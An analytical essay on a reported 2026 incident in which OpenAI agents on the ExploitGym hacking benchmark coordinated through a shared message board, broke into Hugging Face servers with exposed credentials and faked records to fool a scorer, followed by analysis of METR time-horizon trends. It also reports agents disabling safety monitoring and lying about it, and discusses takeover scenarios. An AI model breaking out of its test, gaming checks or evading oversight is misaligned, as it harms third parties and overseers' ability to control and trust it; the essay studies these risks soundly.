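The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

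Many of the tasks were impossible, because the weakness gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of them, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. An agent stuck on one of these tasks noticed traces of other agents on a shared service and left a message asking for ideas.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The stuck agent starts the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents have posted on it |
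| 9 July | It hands its notes to a newer agent, which begins assigning work to others |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins that someone had exposed on the internet, and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents read files on Hugging Face's servers and later run their own commands there. Hundreds join in |
| 12 July | At about 01:30 a large share of the agents stop running at once, for unknown reasons |
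| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were probably responsible |

The agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that Hugging Face uses to process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one of these systems to having high-level access across several groups of servers. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), they also reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. The attack was a serious crime by human standards, but it fell far short of a catastrophe as Clymer and colleagues define it.

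### What the agents were after

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating. So they set out to fool the scorer or tamper with it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out how the scorer worked.

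OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as an attempt to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap.

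The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had never switched on a check of this kind. Most of the work on the board, including the attack, went into defeating that check, when the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

### How long it went unnoticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to distinguish real threats from routine activity. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack "undetected", which is true only of OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack, and only because an alert about its own systems led it to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

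OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. Its agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of these messages, along with internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They rebuilt it, and restarted the tests two days later.

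People noticed these agents three times without ending the activity for good, which counts against the assumption that an agent's failures will get it shut down. A failure can be much less likely to end a campaign than to be noticed.

OpenAI has since installed monitoring that reads agents' written reasoning, and says it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But even if monitoring could have kept the agents under control, that wouldn't show they were unable to do harm.

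### A project that outlived its members

The board showed that a group can have the coherence that premise 1 requires even when its members come and go. About ten hours after starting the board, the first agent met a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent decided to pass on its work and sent the newcomer a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

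The group also kept working after its leaders stopped. Wijk and colleagues identified the 11 most important coordinators of the attack, all of whom had stopped by early 12 July. Activity fell sharply, but OpenAI's timeline shows the remaining agents downloading Hugging Face's private code about 23 hours after the mass exit. On 13 July another agent was coordinating much of what was left.

Mistakes compounded less than they would have for a single agent. On 9 July, one agent volunteered to try to force a restart of its own environment, which other agents hoped would be useful, and it never came back. Within about ten minutes, others had warned the whole board not to repeat the experiment. The same mistake would have ended the project for an agent working alone, but the group lost only one member.

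Agents often took such risks to help others. Some ended their own runs early to gather information, sometimes after other agents pressured them. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

All of this supports Cotra's objection that large projects rarely need one agent to do one long task. It also weakens Cotra's reservation that dividing up a big project might itself be a long job. The agents had no overall plan at the start. They divided the work as they went, and changed direction when one of them posted a promising result. This may work less well for a project whose early choices are hard to reverse.

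However, OpenAI had given some of the agents enough budget to run for many days, including the board's main organiser. The attack therefore doesn't show that agents that can each work for only an hour or two could have done the same.

The record is more mixed than Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 471*, which draws the stronger conclusion that AI systems coordinate better than people, as well as much faster. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents ignored each other's requests to wait, overwrote shared files, and once triggered an unwanted action by posting under the wrong name. After that, some began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

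The more impressive stories also call for caution. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. They warn that it made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. They also couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The broad facts are much more reliable, because the investigators could trace nearly all of a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them.

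### What the time horizon missed

The attack doesn't directly contradict the measurements behind premise 2, because METR trusted none of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody has published a time horizon for the research model that carried out most of the attack.

No time horizon would have predicted the attack, because METR measures one agent at a time on a task it can do alone. The closest thing to a warning in METR's June report was the cheating that interfered with measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon.

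The attack does the most damage to premise 3, that tests don't badly understate what models can do. The message board was in effect a scaffold that the agents built for themselves. It gave them a shared memory, a way to divide work and a supply of tools that others had already tested. Evaluators normally run each agent separately, which hides these benefits. Small budgets would hide them too, because OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the board.

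This doesn't mean that a group of 700 agents can do anything 700 experts could. But a defender of the argument now has to say how capable such a group would be, and that can't be calculated from METR's published horizons.

### What made the attack easier than a takeover

The agents had good conditions for technical work. They could tell whether a command on a server had run, and hundreds of them could try different approaches at the same time. Nearly all of them also shared a narrow aim, so they had little reason to argue about what the group should do.

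The agents did much worse where feedback was missing. An agent could find out whether the scorer would accept its flag only by submitting it, which ended its run. The agents recognized this problem, and some left programs behind to report on the scoring after their runs ended. By 13 July these programs had revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, but they had not shown that the check the agents feared was absent. Adding more agents didn't solve the problem, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and had drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same paper. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in much smaller teams, whose members changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

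This is the best evidence for premise 2 from the attack. A group can recover fairly easily when one member slips, but it may never recover when every member makes the same mistake. A shared mistake would have plenty of time to do damage in an operation that had to deceive banks or investigators for months.

The agents also didn't have to find their own computing power. OpenAI had started them deliberately and was paying for the computers they ran on. A rogue AI that had escaped would have to find enough computing power to run hundreds of agents for days, and somebody would probably notice the expense.

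Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but very rarely considered human investigators. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests intended to fool the scorer, but they are still worrying because they changed the records that people later used to investigate.

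When Hugging Face cut off their access, the remaining agents did little to resist. One reported on the board that its login had stopped working. Another mistook the loss of access for maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered. That kind of error would be serious for an agent in hiding, which has to recognise when somebody is acting against it. But the episode is weak evidence about the group at its best, since the main coordinators had already gone.

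### What was left afterwards

No agent seems to have kept running after the shutdown. OpenAI's report doesn't describe any agent copying its own weights to outside computers. The agents ran programs on other companies' machines, but the models directing those programs stayed at OpenAI. This is an important difference from rogue replication, because OpenAI could stop every agent by ending the tests.

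The agents' work outlasted the agents themselves. OpenAI replaced the shared service and erased the old messages before the tests restarted on 7 July, but agents built a new board within two days. The research model had learned during training to use shared services in this way, so erasing the messages did not remove the habit. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the main board and adopted the practice of signing messages.

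On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. The same day, other agents got deep into OpenAI's own computing systems, which finally set off the alert that led to the shutdown. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, rebuilt the affected systems and blocked ExploitGym. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use.

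Outsiders have not checked most of this later history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an independent analysis only of the events between 7 and 13 July.

If OpenAI's account is right, the agents had found an easy substitute for running continuously. They were not sustaining a rogue deployment in METR's sense between 13 and 19 July, but a developer that keeps starting new agents on systems the old ones have altered may help sustain one. Stopping this took a determined clean-up by OpenAI, which appears to have worked. That fits METR's view that agents could start a rogue deployment but not sustain it.

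### Cotra's reading and a sceptical one

Cotra went into the investigation expecting a few agents to have escaped separately and stolen answer keys. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra compares the attack with the typical known case of reward hacking six months earlier, in which one agent edited a test to make it pass. Against that baseline, Cotra writes, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

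In the takeover route Cotra has in mind, agents inside an AI company set up a hidden group, bring newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the systems meant to find them. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the group gains control over the development of future models. By then governments and armed forces may depend on those models too. In August, Cotra expected that frontier agents would probably be capable of setting up such a group within six months, by the end of February 2027. The prediction covers only that first step, though some readers took it as a forecast of a takeover in six months and couldn't see how one would happen.

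The "50%" is an impression, not a measurement, and it mostly concerns what agents try to do, namely how many of them cooperate, how ambitious their aims are and how far they will go to deceive. The remaining half may be harder. Cotra accepts that the July agents weren't trying hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had worried about human investigators instead of the scorer. The transcripts don't settle this. The agents learned to fake new entries in their records, which took skill, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could see, they never managed to change old ones. Nobody has seen a group of this size try to stay hidden from people for weeks.

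Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, accepts that there are reasons for concern but thinks people are underselling the case for optimism, and compares the test to crashing cars after taking out the seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software it uses for its coding product cut their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym to under 1% of the original rate.

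This comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks ordinary users' agents are about to do the same thing. It doesn't help the inability argument, which has to hold even when safeguards are removed. It also leaves out that these agents attacked a company outside the test. A developer has to run its most capable models without some safeguards to measure them, so it needs other ways to keep the test safe.

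One of Cotra's readers suggests a less dramatic explanation: the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communication and concealment helped them do so. The transcripts largely support this, although some agents also helped others even when this hurt their own tasks. This makes it seem less likely that the agents had a long-term plan to seize power. But it isn't reassuring about their abilities, because agents could get into Hugging Face's servers even with a mundane goal.

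### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Few of the best-known cases from OpenAI and Anthropic look like the attack on Hugging Face.

The nearest parallel is the earlier takeover of OpenAI's shared service. Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access on 26 June and used it for more than a week, until the service broke down on 4 July. They again did this by sharing what they found.

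Other cases needed only a few wrong actions. During training, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a single agent was also responsible for breaching an Australian Medicare data portal in June.

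Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

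An agent that loses track of its work after ten minutes could still send a false tip or switch off a monitor. A short time horizon does not protect against such harm. The argument about dangerous autonomy never covered it, except where one small action, such as disabling a safeguard, makes much greater harm possible.

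## How fast the doubling closes the gap

The claim that AI agents can't yet complete long enough tasks to cause a catastrophe will eventually become false, and how soon depends mostly on how fast time horizons grow. In the 20 months to November 2026, METR's estimates for leading models rose from one hour to about one working week.

| Model | METR's first result | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
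| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1 h | About 15 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 h | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 h | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | 17.4 h (unreliable) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 h to over 270 h (unreliable) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 40 h (rests largely on estimates) | – |

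All the 50% horizons except GPT-6 Astra's come from the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, on which METR re-estimated the older models. The first four 80% horizons come from the original suite, so they aren't strictly comparable with Opus 4.6's. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on the 1.1 suite unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon also depends on how METR counts the model's cheating.

In the year between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, doubling every 3.3 months, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, doubling every 5.4 months. This difference could matter a lot if a catastrophe requires dependable agents, but stray failures on easy tasks probably distorted Opus 4.6's curve. METR's refitted figures for Opus 4.6 are about 9 hours at 50% and just over 2 hours at 80%, which imply that both horizons doubled roughly every four months. METR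 expects horizons at even higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months and suspected that it had shortened in 2024. By August there was more evidence of this. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

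In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for models released since 2024. The new tasks explain part of this speedup, because the old ones gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, so the faster growth is confined to recent years.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, which excludes a doubling time of seven months. The new estimate is longer than the 89 days from January, but it isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks had changed again and the interval includes the January figure.

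A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. At the ends of METR's interval, the yearly growth is about 5-fold and 50-fold.

METR's simplest extrapolation, which assumes that the trend continues unchanged, reaches 200 hours in July 2027. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method, one of the original paper's main authors still defended the paper's extrapolation, which reached 167 hours (one month of full-time work) in 2030. The November trend reaches 167 hours in June 2027.

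### The margin and the time it buys

The margin is the length of task at which an agent would become dangerous, divided by the present horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time left is

time left = doubling time × log₂(danger threshold / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. If the threshold is eight times the present horizon, three doublings remain, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

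METR's extrapolation to 200 hours implies a present horizon of about 45 hours, slightly more than a working week. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from there to a work-month of 167 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours. These thresholds are illustrative, since nobody has shown that an agent becomes dangerous at either length.

| Doubling time | Time to a work-month (1.9 doublings) | Time to a work-year (5.5 doublings) |
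|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 4 months (March 2027) | 11 months (November 2027) |
| 3.6 months | 7 months (June 2027) | 20 months (July 2028) |
| 4.9 months | 9 months (August 2027) | 27 months (February 2029) |
| 7 months | 13 months (December 2027) | 38 months (January 2030) |

A work-year is twelve times as long as a work-month, but at 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach it only 13 months later. Raising the threshold from a work-month to a work-year therefore adds little time. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, agents would reach a work-month by the end of 2027.

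Critics of the time-horizon chart usually argue that the horizon overstates what agents can do. If it does so by a constant factor, we can use the same formula to find how much extra time this buys. For example, METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software, so a plan that relied on such tasks would be further out of reach. At 3.6 months per doubling, the extra time is:

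| Reason to discount the horizon | Size of discount | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's human times are all too long by as much as one person's typically differ from another's | 2.3 | 4 months |
| The plan needs 80% reliability | 4 to 10 | 7 to 12 months |
| Real work is ten times harder than the tests | 10 | 12 months |
| Naam's ratio for work at OpenAI is right | 33 | 18 months |
| The plan depends on visual computer use | 40 to 100 | 19 to 24 months |
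| The plan needs 99% reliability, and the hazard rate is constant | 69 | 22 months |

So a tenfold gap between tests and real work delays the danger by only about a year. Smaller corrections hardly matter. METR's March 2026 correction, which shortened recent horizons by up to 20%, adds a delay of about five weeks.

The discounts can be combined by adding the months, but some overlap. For example, Naam's ratio already assumes 80% reliability, and METR's 20-hour limit already allows for some messiness.

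Naam argues that horizons in real work are growing more slowly than the forecasts assume. This is potentially a much stronger objection than the ratio of 33, because slower growth would make much more difference than a constant discount. OpenAI's figures for delegated work imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would reach a work-month in about two and a half years. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16 in seven months, and at that rate it would take 18 years to reach a work-month. The 18-year figure deserves little weight, though, because impossible tasks may be keeping the 80% horizon short.

 

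### The record of forecasts

Some forecasts made in 2025 predicted much faster growth than occurred. According to ryan_greenblatt, there had been reasonably compelling arguments that developers would reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 by scaling up reinforcement learning. METR first estimated the horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at 2 hours 17 minutes.

The 80% horizon curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was also too steep. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that GPT-5 had raised the record only from 20 minutes to 25. A commenter, β-redex, replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would get there. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon that December was 27 minutes, so the curve was about nine times too high.

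In 2026, forecasters more often underestimated growth. On 14 January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra had raised the median in case growth had sped up. Five weeks later, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, half of Cotra's median with ten months left in the year. GPT-6 Astra has since reached about 40 hours, although METR measured it on different tasks.

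METR's own worst-case projection for April 2026, 13 hours 25 minutes, did better. METR measured GPT-5.4 at 5.7 hours that month. But the projection covered only OpenAI. In May, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 17.4 hours, so the same bound would have failed for Anthropic within weeks.

These errors went in both directions, so no simple correction applies to the next forecast. They were also large compared with the time left. A ninefold error equals about a year of growth at the present rate, while the extrapolation reaches a one-work-month time horizon in seven months.

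### Why growth might speed up

The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI now does some of the work of improving AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the best evidence of this. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

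Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks to avoid helping competitors, so it's hard for outsiders to check these conclusions. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

The data that Anthropic let METR publish also allow a less dramatic reading. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a jump with Mythos was followed by a more moderate acceleration to 1.63 times the earlier rate. This fits the published points quite well. The distinction matters because a faster rate, unlike a single jump, keeps shortening the time left.

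METR's assessment also can't be converted directly into a doubling time for horizons, because it measures one company's models on a different scale. The 3.6-month estimate probably already includes some of the same acceleration, so dividing it by 1.9 would count that part twice.

A pilot experiment by METR supports the idea that newer models help researchers more. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But the pilot tested only one task, with a result that is very easy to measure, so the benefit may be smaller in research that depends more on judgment.

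If better models keep speeding up the work on their successors, each doubling will take less time than the one before. The table shows what happens if the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter or longer than the last.

| Length of each doubling | Time to a work-month | Time to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 6.5 months | 16 months |
| Unchanged | 6.8 months | 20 months |
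| 10% longer than the last | 7.1 months | 25 months |

The acceleration hardly affects when models reach a time horizon of one work-month, which is fewer than two doublings away, but it matters a lot for more distant thresholds. METR's January note makes a similar point about the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which changing how much harder or easier each doubling gets could move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

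The same note gives a theoretical reason to expect acceleration eventually. An AI that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the doubling time would have to shrink at some point, though we can't tell from this when that will happen.

METR's assessment greatly changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. The speedup also came five months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted, even though that scenario's horizon curve was much too steep. The speed of AI research may therefore not track the horizon closely.

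Lifland and colleagues now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They used several methods to estimate when it will arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
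| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These methods all depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The February estimate is the weakest, because it comes from a model under which METR's result was very unlikely. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 times in May, it gave a later date. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors.

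### Why growth might slow down

Reinforcement learning may have temporarily boosted the growth of time horizons. If a developer raises reinforcement learning's share of training computation from 1% to 50%, the computation spent on it grows 50-fold even if the total stays the same. That share can then only double before it reaches 100%, after which reinforcement learning computation can grow only as fast as the total. If such a shift caused much of the recent speedup, the doubling time could return towards seven months.

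The evidence for this is mixed. ryan_greenblatt noted in 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced very large jumps in ability. The 3.6-month doubling time also suggests that the boost had not run out by November 2026, though a trend fitted to past models would be slow to show a recent change.

Reinforcement learning also helps less with tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. If a dangerous plan depends on such judgment, the horizon on checkable software tasks could reach a work-year well before an agent could carry out the plan.

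Shortages of computing power for experiments and of easy ideas could also limit AI's contribution to research. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate. AI therefore has to speed up researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new pace.

Cotra nevertheless thinks the speedup could compound very rapidly, since better models are better at research. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI already makes them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports can be far too high, but even if the true figure were much smaller, it would be unclear whether the difficulty or the help from AI will grow faster.

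Past horizons can't show which growth curve is right, because the four in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fit them about equally well. Errors in the human task times matter much less. They would move the date when horizons reach a work-year by at most about two months, judging by their small effect on the doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

### How long a safety verdict lasts

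When METR declared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max safe in November 2025, the model's measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a seventh of the 20-hour limit. At one doubling every 131 days, horizons would reach the limit in about a year. METR wisely claimed safety for only six months. After seven months it could no longer measure OpenAI's newest model reliably, and after a year GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about twice the limit.

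At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 3.2-fold in six months. But a verdict meant to hold for six months needs a larger margin than this, because developers have stronger models than the ones they release. METR assumed in 2025 that OpenAI's internal models might be 60 days ahead. Testing adds at least another week or two to the delay, and METR may not publish the result until much later.

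If we allow two months for the internal lead and one month for testing and publication, a verdict meant to hold for six months has to cover nine months of growth, during which the horizon increases by a factor of 5.7. For a threshold of one work-month, the tested model's horizon would have to be below about 30 hours, which the best public models already exceed. For a threshold of one work-year, it would have to be below about 350 hours, so a six-month verdict would still be possible.

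Even that leaves less room if growth is at the fast end of METR's interval. With a doubling time of 2.1 months, horizons grow almost 20-fold in nine months, so the tested model's horizon would have to be below about 100 hours. A present horizon of 45 hours is under that limit, but if errors in the human times make the true figure 2.3 times as long, it is at the limit.

The horizon can also jump more from one model to the next than the trend predicts. It grew about 2.4-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would have predicted 1.6-fold growth. A verdict meant to cover a developer's next model needs some extra margin for such jumps.

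Outside reviews of developers' own assessments have taken even longer than METR's tests. METR's critical review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report came out in May, after Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview. At the current rate, horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, four months earlier, which is enough time for horizons to more than double.

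METR never measures some models. In August 2026, its public list had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR says it can't promise to cover every notable release. Measurement will also get harder soon, because the longest tasks in METR's newest suite take a person about 200 hours, and its extrapolation reaches that length in July 2027. Unless METR adds longer tasks before then, it will again be unable to show that the best models fall below a limit of a few hundred hours.
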